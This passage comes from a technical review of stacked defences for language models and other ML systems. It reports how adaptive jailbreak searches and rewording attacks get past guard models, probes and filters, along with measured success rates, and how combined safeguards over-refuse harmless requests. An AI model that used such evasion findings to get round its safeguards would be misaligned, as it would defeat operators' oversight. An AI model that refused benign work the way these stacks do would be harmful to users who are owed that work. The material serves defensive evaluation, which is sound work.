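| Extraction of hidden information | 100.0% | 15.2% | 0% |

An operator who already runs PromptGuard 2 and adds LlamaGuard gets a great deal of added protection against plain harmful requests but none against extraction, because PromptGuard 2 already caught every extraction attack. More than a third of indirect injection attacks would get past both defences even if their misses overlapped as little as possible. An average across the four types of attack would hide these differences. The pair would wrongly flag between 3.0 and 3.4 per cent of harmless prompts, whichever type of attack the operator was worried about.

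So a layer's value in a stack depends on which attacks the other layers already stop. Working that out takes a table with a row for each attack family and a column for each defence. Luo and Han kept their own table manageable by choosing representative attacks from each group. They cite two earlier comparisons that found no defence to be best against everything. Even a strong layer's results can vary a lot between families. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested let through 3 per cent of harmful requests under one attack family and 19 per cent under another.

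Even a complete table of separate attack families may leave something out, because an attacker can combine two strategies in one message. Wang (2026) argues in *AttackEval* that this may succeed where each strategy alone would fail. The headline success rate of 97.6 per cent for a combined attack is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wang calculated it rather than measuring it. The calculation takes the chance that at least one of two independent attempts gets through, about 87 per cent, and adds an assumed bonus for combining them. But a combined message is a single attempt, and it may carry the features that gave away each of its parts. Only a test of the combined message would show whether it does better or worse.

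### Whether one strong attack would be enough

A defence that falls to a strong adaptive attack has failed, whatever it scores against other families of attack, because one successful attack is enough to show that it can be beaten. Someone might object that this makes the table unnecessary, since an adaptive attacker may use any family, and a defence that withstands a strong adaptive attack should withstand weaker ones too.

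A defence that survives one kind of attack may still fail against another. Four of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied had already been tested with AutoAttack, the leading automated attack on image classifiers in 2020. AutoAttack succeeded only partly against two of the four, but attacks designed by hand broke both completely. On a selection of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while human attackers, taken together, succeeded every time. Tramèr and colleagues also say that, for any given attack, it is possible to build a weak defence that stops it.

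They also thought that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but in *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), an AI agent working by itself defeated 13 per cent of a set of real defences for image classifiers. Current agents would probably defeat far more. Ma and colleagues' search also runs without a human. It starts from known attacks, chooses among a list of strategies, and changes only text that an agent will read while doing its work. Better automation makes each test harder to pass, but a search still covers only the routes it can take. A search that used only the shop's chat window would never show what a planted product review could do, however much computing power it had.

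Keeping the scores for each family of attacks separate also helps the shop choose which two layers to combine. If adaptive attacks beat every layer more than 90 per cent of the time, the layers' worst-case scores are nearly identical and don't help with that choice. Many real attackers also just copy attacks that worked for others, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks of that kind.

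## How can one defence weaken or strengthen another?

The calculations so far have assumed that a layer behaves the same way in a stack as it does alone. Two layers may miss the same attacks, but the guard model gives the same verdict on a message whether or not the input filter is on. That is true if the filter only blocks messages or passes them on unchanged. Suppose the shop installs a filter that deletes odd strings of characters and passes on the rest of the message, so that the guard model reads a different text. If the guard model had learned to treat such strings as a sign of an attack, it may accept a request it would have blocked. If the string was there to confuse the guard model, it may block a request it would have accepted.

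A layer that misses the same attacks as another at worst adds no protection, but one that changes another layer's input or behaviour can make the stack weaker than it was before.

### Measuring an interaction

To find out how two defences affect each other, the shop needs four measurements: with neither defence, with each one alone, and with both. This is the smallest factorial design, a type of experiment that tests defences in every combination. Suppose it gives these attack success rates:

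| | Without guard model | With guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 80% | 40% |
| With filter | 40% | 20% |

Two defences interact when their combined effect differs from the effect predicted from each alone. That prediction depends on how you combine the separate effects. Here, 80 per cent of attacks succeed with no defence, 40 per cent with either defence alone and 20 per cent with both. Each defence alone removes 40 percentage points, so if you add the effects, no attacks should succeed against both, and the measured 20 per cent is a shortfall of 20 points. But each defence alone also halves the success rate, and halving 80 per cent twice gives the measured 20 per cent, so there is no interaction if you multiply the effects.

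Statisticians often use a third scale, the odds of success against failure. The odds are 4 to 1 with no defence and 2 to 3 with either defence alone, so each defence divides them by six. Dividing by six twice gives odds of 1 to 9, or a 10 per cent success rate. The measured rate is 20 per cent, so the two defences together again protect less than predicted.

Multiplying is the most natural choice for layers that check a message in turn. It gives the right answer when the layers' misses are independent among the attacks that would succeed against the chat model alone. Adding the reductions can predict an impossible result. If each defence had lowered success from 80 to 30 per cent, the predicted rate with both would be minus 20 per cent. But percentage points matter to the shop's budget, because the guard model stops 40 attacks in 100 on its own and only 20 once the filter is in place. A claim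 that two defences do or don't interact therefore means little unless the scale is stated.

Even on the multiplied scale, an interaction can appear without either layer affecting the other. If the filter and the guard model stopped exactly the same attacks, 40 per cent would get past both, twice the prediction, although neither had changed the other's behaviour. The shop can check by taking the messages that pass the filter and comparing the guard model's verdicts on them with the filter on and off. If the verdicts are the same, the layers merely overlap.

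A rise in attack success is easier to interpret. If every layer only blocks and the attacks are fixed, any attack that gets past both layers would also have got past either one alone, so adding a layer can't raise the success rate except by chance. If the rate rises by more than chance would explain, the new layer must be doing something other than blocking. This is true on all three scales.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) found rises of this kind in *NRT-Bench*, which simulates the control room of a nuclear power plant. A team of language-model agents runs the control room while an attacker sends them messages. An attack succeeds if the plant loses one of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determines without a judge. Lee and colleagues replayed the same recorded attacks against four models with different defences switched on. The same stack of guardrails could lower attack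 success for one model and raise it for another, and so could an agent that advises the team on safety. The attacker cannot have caused this by adapting, because the messages were fixed. But both defences could change how the team behaved, because the guardrails can modify messages as well as block them, and the other agents read the adviser's reports.

### Why protections conflict

A defence conflict is a case in which adding one defence reduces the protection given by another. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, looked for conflicts among protections for image classifiers. Three of these help an owner prove that someone has stolen a model or its training data:

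- A watermark is a set of 100 unrelated images with random labels, which the owner trains the model to memorise. A stolen copy gives the same odd answers.
- Radioactive data contains small alterations, here in a tenth of the training images, that leave a detectable trace in any model trained on it.
- Dataset inference plants nothing, and instead tests whether a suspect model has learned similar features to the owner's.

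Szyller and Asokan combined each of these with two protections that change how the model learns. Differentially private training limits the influence of any single training example, to stop anyone working out whether a person's data was used. Adversarial training includes deliberately altered images so that the classifier learns to resist them. Szyller and Asokan trained more than 1,000 models on three standard sets of images.

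| | With private training | With adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Recognition falls from 97–99% to 12–36% | Watermark survives, but accuracy on altered images falls by 7 to 18 points |
| Radioactive data | Trace is weaker but still detectable | Trace disappears |
| Dataset inference | No conflict | No conflict |

The watermark depends on the model memorising a few unusual examples, which private training is designed to prevent. Radioactive data survives private training better, probably because many altered images push the model in the same direction. Adversarial training removes the trace left by radioactive data by replacing every training image, including those that carry the trace, with an altered version.

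Combining defences can weaken a different one than expected. Szyller and Asokan had suspected that adversarial training would harm the watermark, but the watermark survived and the model became less resistant to altered images. They suggest that, inside the model, the randomly labelled images lie closer to the ordinary ones than intended, which makes it easier to push an ordinary image into the wrong category.

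Weakening the settings of either protection did not produce a good compromise. Exempting the watermark images from the privacy limits worked better, restoring recognition to 97 and 99 per cent on two sets of images and 67 per cent on the third, but it is debatable whether training with this exemption still counts as private. A similar exemption did not resolve either conflict with adversarial training. Dataset inference avoided all the conflicts, but it can lead to false accusations against parties whose training data merely resembles the owner's.

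### Predicting conflicts without an experiment

Testing every pair in this way takes a lot of work, so Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, tried to predict conflicts from how the defences work. They name two causes. First, the later defence may remove a weakness that the earlier one relies on. A watermark of the kind above is a backdoor, a hidden response trained into the model, so a defence that removes backdoors will remove it too. Second, the later defence may overwrite changes that the earlier one made.

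Their method, Def\Con, turns these causes into a short series of questions about a pair of defences:

1. Do both act at the same stage, whether before, during or after training? If so, go to question 2, and otherwise to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or all of the training data? If so, predict a conflict, because it will overwrite the earlier one. If not, predict that they are compatible.
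3. Does the earlier defence rely on a weakness, such as a backdoor? If not, predict that they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence protect against that weakness, even unintentionally? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.

Duddu and colleagues compared Def\Con with a simpler rule, under which two defences are compatible if they act at different stages and conflict if they act at the same one. On eight pairs from earlier research, Def\Con correctly predicted seven results and the simpler rule predicted four. Duddu and colleagues had used earlier research to refine Def\Con's questions, so the 30 new pairs that they tested on two image datasets are a fairer test. Def\Con correctly predicted 27 of these, and the simpler rule predicted 18.

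Of the 30 pairs, 22 were compatible, so a method that never predicted a conflict would have been right about most of them. Duddu and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs that a method classifies correctly. Def\Con scored 81 per cent and the simpler rule scored 36 per cent. Def\Con recognised every compatible pair but only five of the eight conflicts. One of the three conflicts it missed disappeared after Duddu and colleagues adjusted the defences' settings, which raised Def\Con's score to 86 per cent.

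These errors are the more dangerous kind, because Def\Con cleared pairs that turned out to conflict. In one pair, adversarial training was followed by pruning, which deletes parts of a model to remove backdoors. On a dataset of faces, accuracy on altered images fell from 37 per cent with adversarial training alone to zero after pruning. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the same parts of the model store both backdoors and resistance to altered images, which none of Def\Con's questions would reveal.

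Def\Con can also predict a conflict correctly but for the wrong reason. It predicts that watermarks conflict with adversarial training because adversarial training suppresses backdoors. But in Szyller and Asokan's experiment, which supplied the correct answer for this pair, the watermark survived and adversarial training became less effective. An operator who trusted Def\Con's explanation would check the watermark when they should check the adversarial training.

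The experiments did not test the prediction about overwriting. Every conflict Def\Con predicted came from question 4. Ten pairs in which both defences act during training would have been the natural test of question 2, but Duddu and colleagues left them for future work.

### When a later update undoes an earlier one

A company may train its language model to refuse harmful requests and later have to remove somebody's personal data from it. Both changes modify the same model. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of defences like these using ConflictEval, an evaluation they built to measure how the second change affects the protection gained from the first.

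They used two defences for each of three risks:

| Risk | Defence | How it changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | DPO | Trains it to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones |
| Safety | CAT | Trains it to respond safely while its input is under attack |
| Privacy | NPO | Makes the text to be forgotten less likely as an answer |
| Privacy | RMU | Scrambles its internal activity on the material to be forgotten |
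| Fairness | Unbias | Trains it to unlearn stereotypes |
| Fairness | Task vector | Counteracts a change to its parameters that is linked to bias |

The six models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with about 1 to 8 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues first taught each model facts about fictitious authors, so that the privacy defences would have something to remove. They then applied one defence, measured the risks, applied a second defence aimed at a different risk, and measured again. Testing all 24 such ordered pairs on each of the six models gave 144 cases.

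To measure how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undoes, Meng and colleagues define the relative regression rate:

relative regression rate = (risk after both − risk after the first) / (initial risk − risk after the first)

All three terms refer to the risk that the first defence targets. A rate of 0 means the first defence's benefit is intact, and a rate of 1 means the risk has returned to its original level. A negative rate means the second defence reduced that risk further. On the smaller Llama model, for example, DPO lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 65 to 46.7 per cent. NPO then raised it to 51 per cent, reversing 4.3 points of DPO's 18.6-point reduction, so the rate is 0.23.

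Meng and colleagues count a case as a conflict if the second defence reduces the risk it targets while the risk targeted by the first defence rises. They found conflicts in 57 of the 144 cases.

| Target of the first defence | First risk rose (conflict) | No change | First risk fell further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 30 | 0 | 18 |
| Safety | 18 | 0 | 30 |
| Privacy | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| All cases | 57 | 6 | 81 |

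The second defence thus helped the first more often than it harmed it. In the most extreme case, on the larger Qwen model, a task vector applied after DPO reduced safety risk almost three times as much as DPO had. The ratio may be that large partly because DPO had done little to reduce risk on that model.

The second defence did not undo the whole benefit of the first in any of the conflicts. The largest loss was on the smaller Gemma model, where Unbias undid 80 per cent of DPO's gain. In 26 of the 57 conflicts the loss was less than a tenth of the original gain, and in one it was 0.04 per cent. Meng and colleagues trained each pair only once per model, so they warn that the counts describe these runs and do not estimate how often conflicts would appear in repeated runs. Losses of less than a tenth could easily disappear on a second run.

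When CAT followed either fairness defence, it undid between 19 and 72 per cent of the fairness gain on each of the six models, a pattern too regular to put down to chance. Those 12 cases are two-fifths of all the conflicts in which a fairness defence was applied first.

Few of the other pairs behaved so consistently. Applying NPO after DPO undid 70 per cent of the safety gain on the smaller Gemma model, but on the larger one it lowered the success rate of harmful requests further, from 26.7 to 14.4 per cent. The outcome also depends on more than which risks the two defences target. On the smaller Llama model, NPO raised safety risk after DPO but lowered it after CAT, although DPO and CAT are both safety defences.

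The order also matters. On the smaller Llama model, RMU undid 31 per cent of DPO's safety gain when applied second. When DPO was applied second, it slightly increased RMU's privacy gain. These results concern different risks, so they do not show which order produces the better model. To choose an order, a company would have to compare both risks in the two finished models.

ConflictEval also gives the first real test of Def\Con's prediction about overwriting. Five of the six defences retrain the model, so Def\Con would predict a conflict for every pair drawn from those five. Only 37 of the 96 cases involving these pairs were conflicts, even counting the tiny ones. A later update therefore doesn't always overwrite an earlier one, although Duddu and colleagues tested Def\Con on image classifiers and did not tune it for language models.

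The relative regression rate omits one of the four measurements needed to show an interaction, the effect of the second defence on a model without the first. CAT might make any model more biased, including one without fairness training. In that case, it would be adding a separate harm more than undoing the fairness training. The result is equally bad for a company that wants a fair model, but the remedy may differ.

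Meng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' internal activity in 11 selected cases. For each risk, they identified a direction in which pushing that activity makes the risky behaviour more likely. They then checked whether the second defence moved the activity back towards where it had been before the first defence. It did in all eight cases where protection weakened, and in none of the three where protection did not weaken. But the size of the movement was a poor predictor of the size of the loss, and the case with the largest loss, 70 per cent, had one of the smallest movements.

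Meng and colleagues also tried a remedy that penalises the second defence during training whenever its changes oppose those made by the first. It eliminated the loss in all six conflicts they tried it on, and the second defence kept at least 97 per cent of its benefit. This is good evidence that some conflicts are avoidable, though all six came from the 11 they had used to develop their explanation.

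The shop's filter, guard model and output check are separate programs, so retraining one does not alter the others. But the shop is also protected by the chat model's own refusals, which can weaken when the model's developer updates it for an unrelated reason. Any earlier test of the stack would then be out of date, even though the shop had changed nothing.

### When one layer gets in another's way

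Separate programs can interfere with each other too, sometimes for mundane reasons. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) studied defences against memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants text that an agent stores and later retrieves as fact. Three defences screened each turn of a conversation before the agent stored anything from it: a filter for suspicious phrases, a check on where the text came from, and an anomaly detector that used a language model to flag suspicious turns. The fourth, a reranker, used the same model to check whether each memory the agent retrieved to answer a question was trustworthy.

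Bhowmik stacked the defences by wrapping them around one another, with the memory store in the middle. The reranker was written to access the store directly, so it failed on every question once other defences were in between. Testing the reranker alone could not have revealed this fault.

Bhowmik noticed the fault because the program crashed, and fixed it before the reported runs. An earlier version of the code treated a failed verdict from the language model as approval. If the code had handled this fault the same way instead of crashing, the reranker would have approved every memory while appearing to work.

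The reported runs tested the repaired defences in ordinary use, with no attacks. The agent answered 255 questions about five long conversations, three times for each set-up. Neither the single defences nor the full stack caused a detectable loss of accuracy, although the experiment could easily have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. The anomaly detector added 1.5 per cent to the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes), the reranker added 3.0 per cent, and the stack added 4.5 per cent, the sum of the two. The other two defences never blocked anything and used no tokens.

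An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker reduced accuracy by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the test with the reranker had used a different language model from the baseline, and that this difference accounted for 2.9 of those points. A comparison meant to isolate one layer can easily include the effect of another change made at the same time.

Accuracy was also a poor guide to how often the reranker withheld memories. On its own, it withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of questions, and the memory's content gave any justification for only 2 of 50 sampled decisions. In the full stack, it withheld memories from 8.0 per cent of questions. Adding other layers made the reranker raise fewer false alarms, but in the test of seven safeguards described in the next section, combining the layers caused extra refusals.

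The reranker probably withheld fewer memories in the stack because the anomaly detector had changed which memories reached it. When the detector blocks a turn, the agent extracts different memories from later turns. The detector blocked one turn in each of three conversations, and in those three the reranker withheld memories 104 times on its own and 30 times in the stack. In the two conversations where the detector blocked nothing, the reranker withheld memories 65 times on its own and 71 times in the stack.

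Bhowmik does not treat the difference as an interaction, because the reranker read a different store in each condition. This caution is reasonable. Stores also vary from one build to the next, and the repeated runs of these three conversations were nearly identical, so the evidence amounts to about three comparisons. But an early layer would affect a later one by changing the store, so the pattern is worth testing properly.

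### Inspecting encrypted connections

The same kind of conflict has affected millions of internet connections. Browsers use HTTPS to encrypt their traffic with a website and check the website's certificate, which proves its identity. Encryption also hides malicious software from antivirus programs and company firewalls, so many of these products intercept the connection. The browser's encrypted connection then runs only as far as the product, which inspects the contents and opens a second encrypted connection to the website. The browser accepts this because the product or an administrator has configured it to trust certificates that the product issues.

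After that, the browser can no longer check the website's certificate or choose the encryption used on the second connection. The connection's security depends on the product, however good the browser's protections are. Durumeric, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception*, measured the consequences in 7.75 billion connections from 2015 and 2016. They detected interception by looking for connections that were labelled as coming from a particular browser but offered encryption options that browser would not.

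| Where the connections arrived | Intercepted | Share of intercepted connections that became less secure |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 4.0% | 97% |
| Popular shopping sites | 6.2% | 32% |
| Cloudflare, a network that delivers websites (US traffic) | 10.9% | 54% |

Between 10 and 40 per cent of the intercepted connections offered encryption methods known to be broken, so an attacker on the network could have decrypted them. Interception helped some older browsers, because the intercepting product supported better encryption than they did, but these gains were small compared with the weaknesses it introduced.

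Durumeric and colleagues also tested the products themselves. With default settings, 11 of 12 corporate products left connections open to known attacks, and 18 of 20 antivirus and other programs for personal computers made connections less secure. Some did not check the website's certificate, which would let an attacker impersonate any site. Testing how much malicious software these products catch would not have revealed these flaws, because the flaws weakened a different defence.

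The study measured weaknesses in connections rather than actual attacks, and did not count the malicious software that inspection stopped, so it cannot show whether users were worse off overall. *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, advises organisations that decide they need inspection to make sure that their product checks certificates correctly. Inspection also need not weaken connections. The three products that did not weaken them in Durumeric and colleagues' tests all offered the website the same encryption methods that the browser had offered them.

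## What happened when seven safeguards were tested singly and together?

An operator can measure how many attacks a stack of safeguards lets through by attacking the whole stack, or estimate the number from tests of each layer. Alotaibi and Ahmed did both with the same chat models, harmful requests and seven safeguards, so their study shows how far the two results differ.

### The stack and the attacks

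A message meets the seven safeguards in this order:

| Safeguard | What it does |
|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text containing very improbable passages |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks text made of unusual-looking tokens, without using a model |
| Middle probe | Looks for signs of a harmful request in the chat model's internal activity, about halfway through its processing |
| Early probe | Does the same at an earlier point |
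| Guard model | Classifies both the request and the reply, using a separate language model with 8 billion parameters |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds fixed instructions that make the chat model more inclined to refuse |
| Perturbation aggregator | Gives the chat model four copies of the message with a tenth of the characters changed, then returns an answer or a refusal, whichever is more common |

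The first five can block a message. The priming prompt and the aggregator block nothing, but change how the chat model produces its reply.

The two chat models, Vicuna and Llama-2, were open models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each. Alotaibi and Ahmed made Vicuna their main target because its safety training is weak, and a test can reveal shared failures only if the safeguards sometimes fail. The 100 harmful requests came from a public benchmark that pairs each one with a similar but harmless request. Another 400 harmless requests came from a collection designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The filters and probes had thresholds meant to block 1 per cent of a separate set of ordinary instructions.

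The main attack was a genetic search that surrounded the harmful request with fluent sentences and repeatedly recombined the versions most likely to get a compliant reply. It tried about 720 prompts for each goal. The other attack family used a language model to rewrite its own prompt based on the chat model's replies, with about 24 tries for each goal. Both attacks were adaptive, tailoring their prompts to get past each safeguard. Each search ran three times with different random choices, for 300 attempts per safeguard.

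The genetic searches against safeguards started from the prompts that had worked best against the undefended model. These attacks therefore involved more searching in total than the attacks on the undefended model, so a slightly higher success rate does not mean that the safeguard helped the attacker.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

The obvious way to find out whether two safeguards fail together is to attack each one, list the goals that got through, and compare the lists. But an adaptive attacker writes a different prompt for each safeguard, so the lists may agree even if no single prompt would get past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities:

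| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Writes a new prompt for each safeguard | How often the same goal succeeds against both |
| Shared prompts | Sends the same prompt to both safeguards | How often both fail on it |
| Assembled result | Attacks the whole stack | How many goals succeed against it |

The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to shared prompts.

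Suppose an attacker gets 80 goals past the shop's filter and the same 80 past its guard model, using different prompts. Each layer might block every prompt written for the other, so no prompt would get past both. The opposite can also happen, because a search may miss a goal by bad luck. The search against the filter might find prompts for 40 goals and the search against the guard model for a different 40, yet all 80 prompts could get past both layers.

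The shop can't tell from either result what would happen if the attacker targeted both layers at once. In the first case, a new search might find prompts that get past both layers for all 80 goals, or for none. The outcome is even harder to predict when layers change the message.

### How the results changed with the attack

The likelihood filter blocked every request with the optimised suffix but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the genetic search. The middle probe blocked 89 of the plain requests, 22 of those with the suffix and none of the fluent prompts. The token-anomaly filter blocked nothing in any of these tests. Only the guard model was consistently effective, blocking 96 to 98 per cent each time.

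A prompt that passes a safeguard can still fail, because the chat model may refuse it. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also measured how often each attack produced a harmful reply from Vicuna:

| Safeguard | Genetic search | Rewriting model | Fixed suffix | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 32% | 7% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0% | 7% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 32% | 7% |
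| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 29% | 3% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 32% | 3% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 13% | 3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% | 5% | 3% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 0% | 0% |

The rewriting model got past the guard model six times as often as the genetic search did, with a thirtieth of the tries, so a larger budget can't explain the difference. The rewriting model alone accounted for 55 of the 64 attempts that got past the guard in either family. Someone who had seen only the genetic search results would keep the guard model and probably discard the other safeguards.

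Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard is still useful against the rewriting model because about 81 per cent of attempts failed. That is weak support, since 78 per cent failed with no safeguard. The best single safeguard against this attack was the refusal-priming prompt, which did nothing against the genetic search.

The guard probably did poorly because the rewriting model rewords the harmful request until it seems innocent, whereas the genetic search leaves the request intact and surrounds it with text typical of an attack. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives independent evidence that guard models have this weakness. Karne wrote blunt and indirect versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent the same. Llama Guard 3, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, flagged 94 per cent of the blunt versions but 15 per cent of the indirect ones. Gemma-4-31B,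 a much newer chat model than Vicuna, answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones.

### A baseline with no defence

Alotaibi and Ahmed compared the goals that succeeded in the separate searches and calculated φ for all 21 pairs of safeguards. For the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 under the genetic search, which looks like strong evidence that the safeguards have the same weaknesses. An earlier version of the study found values from 0.30 to 0.75 and concluded from them that layers protect less than multiplication predicts.

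In the current version, Alotaibi and Ahmed add a baseline for these numbers. They ran the genetic search three times against Vicuna with no safeguard and compared the runs with each other. The values of φ were 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, averaging 0.62. Since these runs had no safeguard, the agreement must come from the goals, the chat model, the search and the grading.

Only five of the 15 pairs exceeded the baseline of 0.62. The largest excess was 0.026, much smaller than the 0.094 gap between the highest and lowest of the three baseline values. Even the two probes, which use the same chat model's internal activity and learned from the same examples, reached only 0.646. The result was similar with the rewriting model, where one pair exceeded the baseline of 0.30 by 0.03.

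The safeguards' failures are still substantially correlated, with a φ of about 0.6, and goals that succeed against every safeguard are a problem for the operator whatever the cause. But the experiment gives no reason to think that any particular pair fails together because of how the two safeguards work, so an operator could not use these φ values to decide which safeguards to combine.

The six pairs that include the guard model had much lower φ values, from 0.01 to 0.11, but a low φ does not necessarily mean that two safeguards fail on different goals. The guard let through only 3 per cent of attempts and the likelihood filter 72 per cent, and φ cannot exceed about 0.11 when the rates are that unequal. That pair's φ was 0.11, so every goal that succeeded against the guard also succeeded against the filter, and φ was low because the guard rarely failed.

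Most of the agreement in the other 15 pairs probably arises because some goals are much easier than others to achieve with Vicuna. Adjusting for how often each goal succeeded with no safeguard reduced the average φ for these pairs by 71 per cent, from 0.585 to 0.171. Alotaibi and Ahmed also fitted a model in which the safeguards have nothing in common except the difficulty of the goals. It predicts an average φ of 0.487, 83 per cent of the observed value.

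The share that difficulty explains varies. The same adjustment removed 48 per cent of the average φ under the rewriting model and 34 per cent when the genetic search attacked Llama-2. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of safeguards that check an agent's actions, also could not separate difficulty from a shared mechanism.

### Testing safeguards on the same prompts

To measure how many successful prompts the safeguards had in common, Alotaibi and Ahmed took one run of the genetic search against each of the seven safeguards and one against undefended Vicuna. They sent all 800 final prompts from these eight runs to Vicuna with each safeguard in turn, and again with none.

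| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | Attack success | φ with undefended Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Early probe | 0 | 73.5% | 1.00 |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 72.8% | 0.98 |
| Middle probe | 30 | 71.1% | 0.94 |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 71.3% | 0.65 |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 57.0% | 0.44 |
| Guard model | 786 | 1.4% | 0.07 |
| None | 0 | 73.5% | – |

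The likelihood filter and the early probe also had a φ of 1 with each other, because neither blocked a single prompt. Both sets of replies were Vicuna's own, so the calculation compared undefended Vicuna with itself. Without the last column, a reader could mistake this φ for evidence that a text filter and a probe of internal activity have exactly the same blind spot.

The token-anomaly filter and the middle probe did little more. These four safeguards each passed at least 770 of the 800 prompts unchanged, so φ between any two of them is almost no evidence of how they detect attacks. Stricter thresholds might have revealed real differences, but they would also have caused more false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always including the undefended model in such a comparison, which requires only one more run over the same prompts.

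The undefended run also shows that most of the safeguards gave the attacker nothing to adapt to. Excluding the guard model, prompts succeeded 71.7 per cent of the time against the safeguard they were written for and 69.5 per cent of the time against the others. These similar rates are therefore not the sign they would normally be that attacks on one defence also work against others.

The results on Llama-2 show that a high block rate can mean very little protection. The middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts that the searches produced on that model, but Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of those anyway. As a result, almost the same prompts succeeded with the probe as without it (φ = 0.97). The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts, but many of them would otherwise have succeeded (φ = 0.52).

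Karne found a similar problem with newer models. Four guard models and three detectors of internal activity each caught a larger share of the requests that Gemma would refuse than of those it would answer. For some, the first share was more than three times the second.

Testing the model with and without a safeguard on the same prompts also corrected a result that had made the perturbation aggregator look harmful. In separate searches on Llama-2, the attack succeeded 50 per cent of the time against the aggregator and 15 per cent of the time with no safeguard. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed sent the prompts written for the aggregator to undefended Llama-2, 42 per cent succeeded, compared with 53 per cent with the aggregator in place. Most of the apparent harm therefore arose because the search against the aggregator had found more effective prompts. The remaining difference of 11 points could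 be due to chance.

### Attacking the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the genetic search against the full stack on Vicuna, a six-layer version of the stack without the guard model, and four pairs of layers. They compared each result with an estimate based on the separate tests. The estimate counts a goal as successful only if the search succeeded against every layer separately.

| Stack | Estimated from separate tests | Measured on the stack | Best single layer |
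|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle probe and priming prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

The result for all seven layers is weak evidence about the effect of combining them, because the guard model stopped nearly everything by itself. The difference between 2.3 and 3.0 per cent could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on the attack, since the guard performed much worse against the rewriting model.

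Without the guard, the other six layers together let through 57.3 per cent of attempts, 7.4 points fewer than the best of them alone. The estimated improvement was 17.4 points, so more than half of the expected gain did not appear. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone, so adding the weaker layer gave no measurable extra protection against this attack.

The estimate is based on which goals succeeded against each layer, so it is more careful than multiplying the six success rates. Multiplication gives about 14 per cent, which is so low partly because it counts Vicuna's own refusals six times.

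Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that an estimate from separate tests is a best case, and that the gap comes from layers affecting each other. The first conclusion fits all their results on Vicuna, but the second does not follow. The likelihood and token-anomaly filters had a gap of 7 points, even though they had almost no way to affect each other, since both pass messages on unchanged and neither blocked more than a handful of the search's prompts.

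Luck in the searches is a better explanation. The estimate requires every separate search to succeed, while an attacker facing the assembled stack needs only one successful search. Against undefended Vicuna, one search succeeded on 74 per cent of goals. By the formula for the joint miss rate, two such searches with a φ of 0.62 would both succeed on about 67 per cent. This 7-point gap arises with no safeguards present and is about as large as the gaps for the four pairs. Under Alotaibi and Ahmed's model of difficulty, six undefended searches would all succeed on about half of the goals, which is close to the estimate for the six-layer stack.

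The estimate would therefore mislead an operator even if the layers did not affect each other. To find out whether they do, an experimenter would have to compare the measured result with an estimate corrected for luck in the searches.

In the earlier version of the study, the separate tests erred in the opposite direction, overestimating attack success. They predicted that 19 per cent of goals would succeed against the six layers, but the search against the assembled stack failed on all 100 because it found no prompt that every layer accepted. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set that version's thresholds on the same harmless requests they used to count false refusals. When they reset the thresholds on other text, attack success against the token-anomaly filter rose from 35 to 64 per cent, so the first stack was probably harder to get past. They also changed how they ran and repeated the searches,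 and no experiment shows which change reversed the result.

### What the stack did to harmless requests

The results for harmless requests are much better evidence that the layers affect each other. They involved no search that could add chance variation, and the figures for the 100 matched requests were identical in all three runs.

| Requests refused on Vicuna | 100 matched requests | 400 requests designed to provoke refusals |
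|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 8% | 16% |
| Guard model alone | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt alone | 39% | 86% |
| All seven, estimated from separate tests | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, if refusals were independent | 81% | 97% |
| All seven, measured on the stack | 83% | 99.5% |

The 60 per cent estimate counts every matched request that Vicuna refused with at least one of the layers tested alone. It is lower than the estimate that assumes independent refusals because the layers often refused the same requests. That overlap would have helped the operator, but the assembled stack refused all 60 of those requests and another 23 that no layer had refused by itself.

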